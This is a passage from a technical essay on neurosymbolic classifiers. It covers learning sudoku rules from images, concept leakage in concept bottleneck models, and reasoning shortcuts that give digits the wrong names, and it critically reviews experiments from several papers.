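One result suggests how much the design of the neural part can matter. In *Think-Verify-Revise*, Afshari, Basci and colleagues (2026) tested a Logic Tensor Network on ViSudo-PC with a rule equivalent to the one Morra and colleagues used. On grids of English letters, its AuROC was 0.93, compared with 0.65 for the best earlier version. Afshari and colleagues had searched more widely for a good image network, and they checked whether two cells matched by comparing the network's internal representations of the images instead of its digit predictions. They also used datasets with 100 pairs of training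 grids, while the earlier scores came from 50 training puzzles, so some of the gain may come from extra data.

The score rose by 0.28 with the same logic, more than the gap between NeuPSL and the network with the true symbols on any of the four image collections. Since two versions of one logic-based system differ this much, results from a single untuned pixel network are weak evidence of how logic-based systems and neural networks compare.

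### SATNet and the leaked labels

Solving sudokus, a related task, gives stronger evidence about what networks can learn. A solver has to find the missing digits in a partly filled grid, whereas a checker only has to say whether a filled grid is valid. Solving is harder because it can require a long search, which checking never does. But the training data for solving is much better, because a solved grid shows the correct digit in dozens of cells, while a validity label is a single yes or no.

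SATNet, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, seemed to learn both to recognize handwritten digits and to apply the rules of Sudoku. It contains a layer that looks for an assignment satisfying as many learned logical conditions as possible. The layer uses continuous values instead of true-or-false ones so that gradient descent can train it. Its input was a grid with handwritten hints, and the training target was the solved grid.

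The solved grid included the hint cells, so every handwritten hint came with a label. If the input had a handwritten 4 in the top left corner, the target also had a 4 there. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) recount in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* that Chang and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2020 and found that SATNet was ineffective without those labels. SATNet had learned something about the rules, but the experiment didn't show that it could learn to recognise digits from the rules. ViSudo-PC avoids this problem by banning cell labels.

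### Learning the digits and the rules together

Defresne and colleagues built a system that does learn both. First, a small neural network takes the coordinates of two cells and outputs a 9×9 table of costs, one for each combination of digits. For two cells in the same row, the table should have positive costs along the diagonal, where the digits match, and zeros elsewhere. For two unrelated cells, it should contain only zeros. The network is not given definitions of rows or blocks, but it uses the same weights for all 3,240 pairs of cells.

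The standard way to train such a model is to predict each cell from all the others. If $F_{ij}(k, l)$ is the cost of having digit $k$ in cell $i$ and digit $l$ in cell $j$, and $y_j$ is the correct digit in cell $j$, then

$$P(y_i = k \mid \text{the other cells}) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{j \neq i} F_{ij}(k, y_j)\Big).$$

Training a network to predict one missing digit from the rest of the solved grid fails completely on sudoku. Once the network has learned the row rule, it can determine the missing digit from the other eight in the row. Its training error falls to zero, so further training doesn't teach it the column and block rules. But a new puzzle has blanks all over the grid, and it can't be solved with the row rule alone.

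The remedy is to ignore ten randomly chosen cells in each prediction. If some cells in the row are missing, the network needs the column and the block to work out the digit. With this change, 100 solved grids and about three and a half minutes of training were enough to solve all 1,000 test puzzles with 17 hints, the fewest a sudoku can have with only one solution. Defresne and colleagues then converted the learned costs into strict prohibitions and got exactly the 810 constraints of sudoku.

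That last result also applies to checking, because a program with those 810 constraints and the correct digits would label every completed grid correctly. So a neural network can learn the rules of sudoku from very little data if its design suits the problem, but a conventional solver then applies them. This makes the system closer to FFNSL than to an end-to-end network.

In the version with handwritten hints, the system also starts with an untrained digit network, and the training data no longer include labels for the hint cells. (The paper's results table uses the term "grounded" for this task, although elsewhere the paper uses it for the version with labels, and the text describes these hints as unlabeled.) A solver fills in the missing labels with the digits that best fit the current rules and digit predictions, and the system trains on the completed grid. The method therefore isn't really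 solver-free on images, despite the paper's subtitle. Early in training, when the rules are mostly wrong, the system only uses puzzles with few hints, so there are fewer labels to guess.

After training on 9,000 grids, the system solved 93.3% of the visual puzzles (92.1% to 93.4% over repeated runs). Its digit network recognised 98.8% of digits correctly. The test puzzles had 25.5 hints on average, so the network should read every hint correctly in about 73% of puzzles, close to the 69–73% that Defresne and colleagues measured. The other 20 percentage points came from the solver, which changed doubtful digits that broke the rules. A recurrent transformer, a neural network that processes the grid repeatedly with the same layers, recognised digits better (99.4%) but solved only 59–76% of the puzzles.

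The solver's 93.3% isn't comparable with the checkers' accuracies of 62% and 76% on 9×9 ViSudo-PC grids. A solver has to read only about 26 digits, while a checker has to read all 81. A solver's puzzle also has a solution, so any contradiction means that something was misread. When a checker finds a repeated digit, it may be the very mistake that the checker is supposed to find.

### Networks that solve puzzles without explicit rules

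The recurrent transformer is one of several networks that learn to solve sudokus without explicit rules. Defresne and colleagues collected results for puzzles whose hints are digits, not images, and reran some of the systems themselves. Fewer hints generally make a puzzle harder.

| System | Training grids | Average hints in test puzzles | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent relational network | 180,000 | 17 | 96.6% |
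| Recurrent transformer | 180,000 | 17 | 96.7% |
| Recurrent transformer | 9,000 | 17 | 76–78% |
| Diffusion model | 100,000 | 33.8 | 99–100% |
| Diffusion model | 100,000 | 17 | 0.2% |
| SATNet | 9,000 | 36.2 | 95–99.8% |
| SATNet | 9,000 | 17 | 86% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 1,000, in about 1,000 versions each | 24.8 | 55% |
| Defresne and colleagues | 100 | 17 | 100% |
| Defresne and colleagues | 10, in 100 versions each | 24.8 | 100% |

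The networks in the first two rows solved nearly all of the 17-hint puzzles, which is good evidence that neural networks can learn the rules of sudoku, though they needed 1,800 times as much data as the system with a solver. The diffusion model solved almost every puzzle with plenty of hints but almost none with 17, so results on easy test sets can be misleading.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recursive network from 2025, was tested on a different set of puzzles, chosen because they make a conventional solver backtrack many times. That is why it can score lower even though its puzzles have more hints. Defresne and colleagues took its 55% score from the original paper and didn't rerun the model. This one network's score doesn't set a limit on what later recursive networks can do.

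The comparison is also uneven because Defresne and colleagues' network only has to learn the rules, while a solver with decades of development behind it does the search. The other networks have to learn both the rules and how to search, and Defresne and colleagues suspect that their difficulty is with the search. If so, a network's low score on solving puzzles is weak evidence of how well it would check grids, which needs no search.

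Defresne and colleagues also argue informally that learning rules takes less data. They count about $10^{158}$ possible functions from puzzles to solutions, but only about $10^{27}$ possible sets of rules for pairs of cells. They multiply numbers of options where they should raise one to the power of the other, so both counts are far too low. There are 3,240 pairs of cells with $2^{81}$ possible rules each, which makes about $10^{79{,}000}$ sets of rules. The number of functions has more than $10^{82}$ digits. The corrected figures strengthen their point, but a count of all possible functions doesn't show which ones a particular network tends to learn.

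### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, already have a great deal of knowledge from their training. Afshari and colleagues used one, Llama 4 Maverick (2025), to propose rules for ViSudo-PC. They gave it three labelled 4×4 grids and asked for a logical rule. They then trained a Logic Tensor Network on the benchmark with that rule and included the network's score in the next prompt. The loop was supposed to continue until a rule reached an AuROC of 0.95 or the model had made 20 attempts.

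| Images | Attempts | AuROC with the rule found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19 | 0.997 |
| EMNIST (letters) | 13 | 0.901 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 9 | 0.952 |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 20 | No valid rule |

The three successful rules are logically equivalent. Under each of them, different cells in the same row, column or block can't have the same value. For clothing, the model found only part of the constraint. The rule for letters is counted as a success although its score is below the stated threshold of 0.95.

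The prompt gave the model a lot of help. It listed the only five conditions the model could use (same row, same column, same block, same location and same value) and included a hint that the objects might stand for numbers. Anyone who has heard of sudoku could guess the rule from that list, and the model's training data must have contained many descriptions of the game. But the model needed between 9 and 19 attempts and failed on clothing, so it wasn't just reciting the rule.

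Afshari and colleagues then used the MNIST rule on ten other datasets for each image collection. The average AuROC was 0.94 for digits, 0.93 for letters, 0.88 for Japanese characters and 0.87 for clothing. Because the rule came from the digits, the clothing result doesn't show that the system learned to check clothing grids by itself. In all four cases, a separately trained image network recognised the images, and the vision-language model did not help label the test grids.

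The study doesn't report how well Llama 4 Maverick labels grids without the logical check. It therefore can't show whether the check makes the model more accurate, and it is even weaker evidence about newer and stronger models. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing a model the ViSudo-PC test grids, asking it which ones are valid, and comparing its answers with those it gives when it has to list the symbols first.

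### A model that transcribes the grid and runs a program

A model that can run code can also write down the digit in each cell and run a short program that checks for repeats. The digits are human-readable concepts and the program is a set of explicit rules, so the model has built its own concepts-then-rules classifier for this task. Good results from this approach would therefore not clearly be a win for black-box models. A-NeSI's symbolic mode labels grids in the same way, except that people wrote its rules.

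The model would also be vulnerable to misread digits, even if its program applied the rules perfectly. If it misread 1% of cells, it would reject more than half of valid 9×9 grids. It could catch many of these errors by rereading the two cells that seem to clash, as long as it didn't repeat the mistake.

A person can rely on the transcript more readily when the program's output is the answer, because anyone can check the digits and the code. If the model lists the digits and then answers without running any code, the list may have little to do with the answer.

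Such a model wouldn't be a fair entrant in ViSudo-PC, because it would almost certainly have learned to recognise digits from labelled examples elsewhere. It would also need no training grids, which would remove much of NeuPSL's practical advantage. NeuPSL needs few grids because people wrote the rules of sudoku into it, and a model trained on text that contains those rules can write them into a program. If nobody has written the rules down, the model has to learn them from labelled examples, as FFNSL does.

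## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

In Parać's baseball experiment, many concepts did not mean what their names say. Rules that used only a network's predicted concepts classified 91% of video clips correctly, compared with 69% for the network itself, but one of those rules labels a clip "strike" if "the batter fouled it". The problem in Sudoku is different, because training a digit network only on grid labels does not determine which of its outputs should be called "4".

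### Baseball rules that don't follow baseball

Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification*, built the MLB-V2E dataset from 2,000 baseball clips of 12 seconds each. Every clip has one of five labels: strike, ball, foul, out or in play. Roughly, a strike is a pitch the batter misses, or a good pitch the batter ignores. A ball is a bad pitch the batter ignores, and a foul is a hit that goes outside the field of play.

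One hundred and fifty people who knew baseball explained in writing why the clips had their labels, and software extracted the concepts from these explanations rather than from an expert's list. Parać's version splits the explanations into simple sentences such as "The batter hit a fly ball", groups sentences with similar meanings, and keeps the 78 groups that are together most informative about the label. A concept counts as present in a clip if the clip's explanation contains a sentence from that group.

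The labels influence these concepts before any network is trained. Jeyakumar and colleagues group phrases by the labels they go with as well as by their wording, since otherwise "inside the strike zone" and "outside the strike zone" would end up in one group. Some concepts, such as "It was a strike", state the label itself.

Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train a bottleneck model. Joint training adjusts both halves at once to reduce the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, so a small $\lambda$ makes the model almost an ordinary end-to-end network. Sequential training trains the concept half first, freezes it, and then trains the label half on the concept half's predictions. Independent training trains the label half on the true concepts instead. Parać tried joint and sequential training, and then learned rules from the joint model's predicted concepts.

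| Classifier | What it receives | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | Video | 0.687 |
| Bottleneck model, joint | Video | 0.685 |
| Bottleneck model, sequential | Video | 0.579 |
| Learned rules | Concepts predicted by the joint model | 0.910 |
| Small neural network | Concepts mined from the explanation | 0.820 |
| Best possible classifier | Concepts mined from the explanation | 0.877 |
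| Language model | The whole written explanation | 0.953 |

The joint bottleneck model was as accurate as the end-to-end network, but its concept precision was only about 17%. When it predicted a concept, the clip's explanation contained that concept about one time in six. Jeyakumar and colleagues had reported an AuROC of 0.88 for the concepts in their own version, but a high AuROC is compatible with low precision when concepts are rare. For example, if a concept occurs in 5% of clips, and a network detects it in 80% of those and wrongly detects it in 15% of the rest, its precision is only 22%.

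The solution that Parać prints has 12 rules. Here are six of them:

| Label | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Strike | The batter fouled it |
| Strike | The batter did not swing, and the ball was hit |
| Foul | The batter hit the ball into foul territory, and the batter hit the ball |
| Out | The batter hit a fly ball, and it hit the ground |
| Out | The batter hit the ball for a foul ball, and it was caught |
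| In play | The batter hit the ball in the air |

Some of these make sense. For example, a batter is out when a fielder catches a foul ball in the air. Most fouls are strikes under baseball's official rules, but this dataset labels fouls separately, so the first rule should be wrong here. The second describes something that almost never happens, and a fly ball that hits the ground is normally not an out.

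### What the jump to 91% can show

Parać suggests that the network uses concepts as proxies for its own features, and attributes the difference in accuracy to an architecture with only a single linear layer. A weak layer could explain why the rules did better only if it came after the concepts. The rules use the same concept predictions as the bottleneck model, so a weak layer before the concepts would have hurt both.

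This is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points. In Jeyakumar and colleagues' experiments, replacing a multilayer label predictor with a linear one lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 68.4% to 66.9%. The end-to-end network, which had no concept bottleneck, also did no better than the bottleneck model.

The rules can't add information about the video, so everything they needed for 91% accuracy was already in the predicted concepts. A small neural network could represent 12 rules with at most three conditions each. The obvious control is to train such a network, or a decision tree, on the same predictions. Parać compares the rules only with the two original networks, so the experiment can't show that logic is better than a neural network at this step. A jump this large also calls for a check that the concept network never trained on the test clips, because a network that has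 memorised a clip's label can pass it on through the concepts.

The size of the jump is a reason to suspect concept leakage. Parać calculates the best accuracy that any classifier could get from the mined concepts by giving each combination of concepts its most common label. This limit is 87.7% on the test clips, but the rules scored 91.0%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines concept leakage as exactly this surplus, which here would be 3.3 points. The standard deviation of the rules' accuracy is 2.3 points, so the surplus alone is weak evidence. But 87.7% is a generous limit because it uses the test labels to choose the best answers. A network that had to learn from the training clips reached only 82%.

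This may be partly because the network detects events that people saw but left out of their written explanations. Another of Parać's datasets has 2,000 pictures of birds and flowers, but the concept "The bird has feathers" occurs only 18 times. If half the pictures show birds, a perfect feather detector would have a measured precision of about 2%. Parać also looked at three random baseball clips and found that most of the concepts predicted for them were correct.

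Missing descriptions can't explain the rule about fouls, though. It comes first in the list, so it labels every clip in which the network detects "the batter fouled it" as "strike". If the network detected that concept mainly in real fouls, the rule would mislabel them, and including it would have had no benefit. The network must therefore detect the concept mostly in clips of strikes, despite the concept's name.

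Jeyakumar and colleagues asked people which of four sets of concepts best explained a baseball clip's label, and 68% of the responses favoured the concepts from their best bottleneck model. This shows that people found those concepts plausible as explanations, but not what made the network predict them.

### How information leaks through a concept

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's predicted value carries information about the label beyond the concept's stated meaning. A network might give "bone spur" a value of 0.31 for patients with mild arthritis and 0.38 for patients with severe arthritis. Both values mean "probably no bone spur", but the label predictor can still use the difference to separate the two groups.

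Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this by training x-ray models with a single concept each and comparing each model's error with that of a predictor given the concept's true value. The table shows three of the ten concepts, and lower numbers are better.

| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 8 | Concept 10 | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
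| Joint | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with only concept 10 does almost as well as one with all ten concepts. The true value of concept 10 predicts arthritis severity poorly, so most of what the joint model passes through that concept must be information other than the concept's value. Models trained sequentially or independently give results much closer to those obtained with the true concept values.

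Training the concept network first and then freezing it doesn't remove leakage completely. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "this digit is a 4" and "this digit is a 5", using images that contained neither, so the correct answer was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second one to predict from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The true concepts are useless for this, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

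The concept network was trained without the odd and even labels, but its outputs still contained information about them. This is because a confidence score depends on how much an image looks like a 4, and odd and even digits differ in this on average. So a probability that expresses doubt also contains information about the image beyond the named concept.

An incomplete list of concepts makes the problem worse under joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues made a task with three random numbers, in which the label is "yes" if at least two are positive. They gave a bottleneck model only two concepts, "the first number is positive" and "the second number is positive". Half the time these agree, which determines the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. (They put the limit at about 83%, but a network given the true concepts scored 75%.) Some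 of their joint models exceeded 90%, because their predictions for the two concepts also carried information about the third number.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a method that adds an unnamed output to carry the information missing from the named concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a third output of this kind, it didn't reliably match the third number, and the named concepts stayed contaminated. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated didn't work either, since two uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

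### Does thresholding help?

Rules need true or false inputs, so a rule-based classifier usually discards the difference between values like 0.31 and 0.38. This reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random boundary an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with true/false values | Accuracy with predicted values |
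|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

With 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts, accuracy was 78%. A classifier can therefore do quite well with thresholded concepts that explain nothing.

Joint training weakens the protection further. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight possible combinations, enough to encode all five baseball labels, and the baseball model has 78 concepts. If the joint network turns on "the batter fouled it" for strikes, thresholding leaves that signal intact, and a rule learner will find it. Parać's sequential model better shows what the mined concepts can do. Its concept precision rose to 48% and its accuracy fell to 58%. Parać doesn't report how well rules would do with those concepts.

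Another option is to restrict how concepts may affect the label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a fixed structure of permitted links reduced leakage. In the baseball task, a person could write the rules by hand and apply them to the predicted concepts. If the concept "the batter hit the ball into foul territory" accurately describes the clips it is assigned to, a rule that labels those clips "foul" should work. A large drop from 91% would show how much of the accuracy depended on hidden meanings.

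Leakage is hard to spot from accuracy alone, because it tends to raise accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because the name helps predict that the person is male. The paper's test starts with the concepts whose true values are least correlated with the label. It trains one simple classifier on those true values and another on the predicted values. If the second does better, the difference measures leakage.

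*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage because a model restricted to its bottleneck can lose a lot of accuracy. Allowing leakage to keep that accuracy is reasonable if the concepts are only meant to help the model predict, but not if a person is going to read a concept such as "young" and believe it.

A network can also predict a concept from parts of the image that the concept doesn't name. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output, and found that the prediction for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that bird models could predict bill length when no bill was visible. The training data encourage this because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a network that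 recognises a sparrow by its eye can infer its other labels. However, Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may not suit this kind of model.

The sudoku classifiers are less prone to leakage because their digit network sees one cell at a time, so its output for one cell can't contain information about any other. But if nobody labels the digits, the outputs can still have the wrong names.

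### Twenty-four names for the same four digits

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied what they call reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong assignments of meanings to concepts that still give the correct labels under the rules. Training can't correct them, because the loss is already as low as it would be with the intended meanings.

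On sudoku, renaming the digits creates such shortcuts, because the rules only check whether cells match. This holds for any renaming, even when the readings are uncertain. Let $\pi$ be a renaming in which each digit gets a different new name, and let $\pi(\mathbf{c})$ be the grid $\mathbf{c}$ after every digit has changed its name. The rules return the same label for both, so $R(\pi(\mathbf{c})) = R(\mathbf{c})$. If the renamed network gives $\pi(k)$ the probability that the original gave $k$, its probability for a label is

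$$P_\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{\mathbf{c}\,:\,R(\pi(\mathbf{c}))=y} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(c_i \mid x) = P(y \mid x).$$

Four digits can be named in $4! = 24$ ways and nine in $9! = 362{,}880$. All of these namings fit the training labels equally well, but only one is correct. Adding more grids, valid or invalid, doesn't help. If training picks a naming at random, it gets one digit right on average, whatever the grid size. A figure such as the 93% digit accuracy of NeuPSL's network therefore depends on someone assigning the names, for example by matching each output to the digit it usually marks.

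Replacing probabilities with degrees of truth doesn't help either, because softened rules usually keep the same best solutions, including the unintended ones (*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, 2023). The systems that learn their rules from a pre-trained digit network, such as FFNSL and Prob-FF-NSL, avoid the problem because that network was trained on labelled digits.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) also describes shortcuts that don't involve renaming, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network can obey "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never detecting a pedestrian. Similarly, the digit network that gives all digits equal values in every cell breaks none of NeuPSL's no-repeat rules.

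### When the wrong names matter

Wrong names are harmless if the only goal is to label sudoku grids. The classifier still points to the right pair of cells, and someone who looks at them will see that they match, even if the program identifies them as 1s when they are 4s.

The explanation becomes false as soon as someone relies on the digit itself. Suppose the network has swapped the names of 1 and 4 in the example grid from the beginning, which has 2, 4 and 1 in the top row and two 4s in column 3. It reports two 1s in column 3. When a person corrects the upper one to a 4, the program no longer finds a repeat in that column. Because the network also calls the 1 in the top row a 4, the program reports two 4s there instead. The label is still "invalid", but the explanation is now wrong, because the real repeat is in column 3 and not in the top row.

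Misnamed concepts can also lead to wrong labels on a new task or new data. Suppose a network learns to add two handwritten digits, and every training example pairs an even digit with an odd one. The network could read each even digit as one too high and each odd digit as one too low, and the errors would cancel in every training sum. For example, it would read 2 and 5 as 3 and 4, which still add up to 7. But given 2 and 4, it would read 3 and 5 and answer 8 instead of 6.

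Training examples that add a digit to itself would rule out this shortcut, since only a 2 added to itself gives 4. So the number of shortcuts depends on the training examples as well as the rules. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, link shortcuts to poor performance on data unlike the training set. High accuracy on test grids from the same generator is not evidence that a model has avoided a shortcut.

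Learning the rules at the same time as the concepts creates still more ways for concepts to differ from their names. If we swapped the names "the batter fouled it" and "it was a strike" in both the baseball network and its rules, every clip would keep the same final label. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites work from 2025 that calls these joint reasoning shortcuts. Only the concept labels tie the names to events in the video, and under joint training Parać's network could depart from those labels whenever doing so improved its outcome predictions.

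### A few labels can fix the names

Sudoku needs very few digit labels. In a 4×4 grid, once a network separates the four digits reliably, one labelled image each of a 1, a 2 and a 3 is enough to name every output, since the remaining one must be the 4. A 9×9 grid needs eight such labels, and labelling five of the nine digits leaves only $4! = 24$ of the 362,880 possible namings. Someone could also add the labels after training by looking at one typical image for each output and renaming the output to match.

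Renaming the concepts works so well for sudoku because the shortcuts only swap the digits' names. If a driving system has a rule to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, its network can use one concept for both and still stop at the right times. Renaming that concept afterwards wouldn't separate the two. To separate them, the network needs labelled examples of both, or situations in which they lead to different actions.

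*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tries to make better use of a small number of labels through prototypes, which are reference examples of each concept. The network classifies a new image by comparing it with the prototypes, so similar images tend to get the same concept. The paper proves that this greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if images of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. It reports significant improvements in learning the right concepts from very few labels on two synthetic tasks and on real driving scenes.

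The tasks come from rsbench, a collection of problems that are prone to shortcuts. It also includes a formal procedure for checking whether a task allows them. A line of algebra is enough to count the shortcuts in sudoku, but it's easy to miss one by hand when a task has dozens of concepts and rules. ViSudo-PC scores classifiers on grid labels, so a system can rank first with any of the wrong namings.

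A second task can replace concept labels. Suppose some training examples also give the sum of two cells that hold different digits. If a network gets the sums right for the pairs 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, it must name all three digits correctly. On a 4×4 grid, the sums eliminate the 23 wrong namings without any digit labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to reasoning shortcuts, lists such multi-task learning among the remedies, along with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell similar images from dissimilar ones. On sudoku, contrastive learning could help separate the digits but couldn't name them.

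### Can a classifier be honest about not knowing the names?

If nobody can supply labels or a second task, users should at least be able to tell when the classifier's names are arbitrary. One way to check is to train it several times from different random weights and compare the names. If two networks each name four digits at random, the chance that their names match is 1 in 24, so the names would very likely differ even if both networks labelled every grid correctly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts* describes a related method, BEARS (2024), which uses Bayesian estimation to express uncertainty about concepts that shortcuts may affect.

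A single classifier can't express this uncertainty if it treats the concepts as independent given the input, as Valentin and colleagues do. The two traffic lamps pose the same problem. Suppose two cells match, and each holds a 1 or a 2. If nothing shows which name belongs to which digit, the reasonable belief is that both are 1s or both are 2s, with even odds. But an independent model that gives each digit a probability of 0.5 in each cell puts the chance of a match at only 0.5. Training on the label therefore rewards it for choosing a name arbitrarily and becoming confident in it.

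On a full 4×4 grid, a network that gave all four names equal probability in every cell would assign "valid" a probability of 288 divided by $4^{16}$, or about 1 in 15 million. It would therefore reject every valid grid, even though its only uncertainty was which name belonged to which digit.

This makes the dispute over the independence assumption easier to settle for sudoku. The defence of the assumption in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* looks right for predicting labels, because several classifiers that assume independence label about 90% of 4×4 grids correctly. But the negative examples that defence relies on can't make the names less arbitrary, since an invalid grid stays invalid when its digits are renamed. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts* cites a 2025 result that the assumption makes shortcuts harder to detect on other tasks too.

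A small change could fix this for sudoku. The classifier could add one variable, shared by all the cells, for which digit each symbol stands for, and give the 24 possible assignments equal probability. Every digit would then have a probability of about one quarter in every cell, but cells with the same symbol would still get the same digit, and the probability of "valid" would not change.

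## Does the result hold on tasks less regular than sudoku?

The result partly holds on less regular tasks. On a card game with exact rules, FFNSL beat its competitors about as clearly as it had on sudoku. On photographs of rooms, where the rules amount to a lookup table, the full system only matched the best competitor. On bird photographs, a concept-based network that also produces logical rules came within 0.15 percentage points of an ordinary image network. Tasks are harder when nobody has a complete list of concepts. Some newer models can avoid losing accuracy on these tasks, but only by letting a neural network choose which rule to apply.

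### Three things that make sudoku easy

Sudoku has a short, exact rule. Its set of concepts is complete, because the digits and their positions contain everything in the images that is relevant to the label. Its labels are also unambiguous, because identical grids always get the same one.

The last two properties affect the classifiers differently when they fail. If the concept list is incomplete, the rules miss useful information in the image, which lowers only the concept-based classifier's accuracy. Both classifiers lose accuracy equally when identical cases can get different labels, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell those cases apart.

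| Task | Rule | Do the concepts settle the label? | Do identical cases get the same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku grid validity | Short and exact | Yes | Yes |
| Card game | Short and exact | Yes | Yes |
| Odd or even digit | Short and exact | Yes | Yes |
| Crop yield | Long and artificial | Yes, by construction | Yes |
| Type of room | One rule per scene | Yes | Yes |
| Leaf species | Supplied decision tree | Only if three leaf features are enough | Yes |
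| Bird species | No short rule known | Probably not completely | Yes |
| Survival after intensive care | No exact rule known | No | No |

### Cards, crops and rooms

Cunnington and colleagues use a four-player card game in which the highest card of the first player's suit wins. A pre-trained network reads the rank and suit of each card from an image, and FFNSL has to learn who wins. It learned that a player loses if they play a different suit from the first player, or if another player plays a higher card of the first player's suit.

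FFNSL learned this from 104 rounds, although there are about 6.5 million ways to deal four cards in order. A random forest and a small neural network needed 10,400 rounds to come close. As in sudoku, FFNSL started with more information. Its background knowledge defined when one card outranks another, while the neural network received the four ranks as numbers and had to learn to compare them.

FFNSL lost its lead when more than about 80% of the images came from a deck designed to confuse the card reader, with other cards visible in the background. The competitors had learned very little about the game and mostly answered "player 1", the most common winner, who won 38.6% of the test rounds. This was more accurate than applying FFNSL's good rules to misread cards.

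The crop task uses real photographs of healthy and diseased plants, but Cunnington and colleagues generated the yield labels artificially. The image network identifies the species and disease, the system receives the location as a number, and the label is a poor, moderate or strong yield. One learned rule predicts a strong yield for anything at location 16. Such rules can be correct for this dataset without being evidence about farming.

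FFNSL learned more accurate rules than its competitors here, even when they had much more data. But the best complete system used an image network designed to estimate its own uncertainty, and some of that system's lead came from better image recognition. On photographs with altered colours, its network recognised 31.8% of the crops, far more than the standard network that all the competitors used.

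The room task is more realistic because its photographs and labels are real. A network recognises 67 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores, and the rules sort them into five groups, such as homes and stores. FFNSL needed 67 rules, one per scene. Their total length is 134 by the measure FastLAS uses, compared with 18 for the sudoku rules.

The advantage of logic largely disappears on this task. A sudoku rule about columns covers every column and every digit, but learning that bookstores are stores doesn't help with bedrooms. On unaltered photographs, the competitors did well with the same amount of training data. FFNSL still learned the mapping more reliably when many training images were distorted, and recovered all of it with up to half of them distorted. But when the complete systems had to label photographs, FFNSL performed about the same as the best competitor. These results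 come from a single run of the experiment.

None of these three tasks includes a comparison with an end-to-end network. The room task would have suited one, since an image network could learn the five groups directly from the same photographs.

### A decision tree for leaves

Valentin and colleagues tested DPNL on photographs of leaves from 11 plant species, with 330 images for training and 110 for testing. A network predicts the leaf's margin (six possible values), shape (five) and texture (four). A fixed decision tree then uses these to identify the species. The training labels give only the species, so the three features are latent concepts.

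| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 0.808 | 0.036 |
| ISED | 0.796 | 0.026 |
| REINFORCE | 0.796 | 0.036 |
| Scallop, most probable proofs only | 0.771 | 0.028 |
| Scallop, exact | 0.769 | 0.029 |
| A-NeSI | 0.729 | 0.091 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.433 | 0.031 |
| NASR | 0.101 | 0.016 |

On average, DPNL gets a little over one more test image right than ISED and REINFORCE, which estimate the training signal from random samples. As on sudoku, the exact methods differ in accuracy, presumably because of the training setup or the implementation. Here they range from 43% to 81%.

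The table has no end-to-end network, so it can't show whether using the tree costs or gains accuracy. I̶n̶ 

The tree also seems to constrain the network very little. The sudoku digit network sees one cell at a time, but the leaf network sees the whole leaf, so it could learn to recognise the species directly and then output any combination of margin, shape and texture that the tree maps to that species. With 120 combinations and only 11 species, it has many combinations to choose from. The network could therefore have reached its accuracy of 0.808 without learning anything about leaf margins, and only labels for the three features could rule that out.

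### Extracting rules from a neural network

FFNSL searches for rules directly. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a neural network on the concepts and extracts rules from it afterwards. An ordinary network uses every concept a little, so the extracted rules would be enormous. The paper's method therefore pushes the network to rely on only a few concepts.

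For each label, let $\gamma_j$ be the total size of the weights leading out of concept $j$. The network converts these totals into shares:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}.$$

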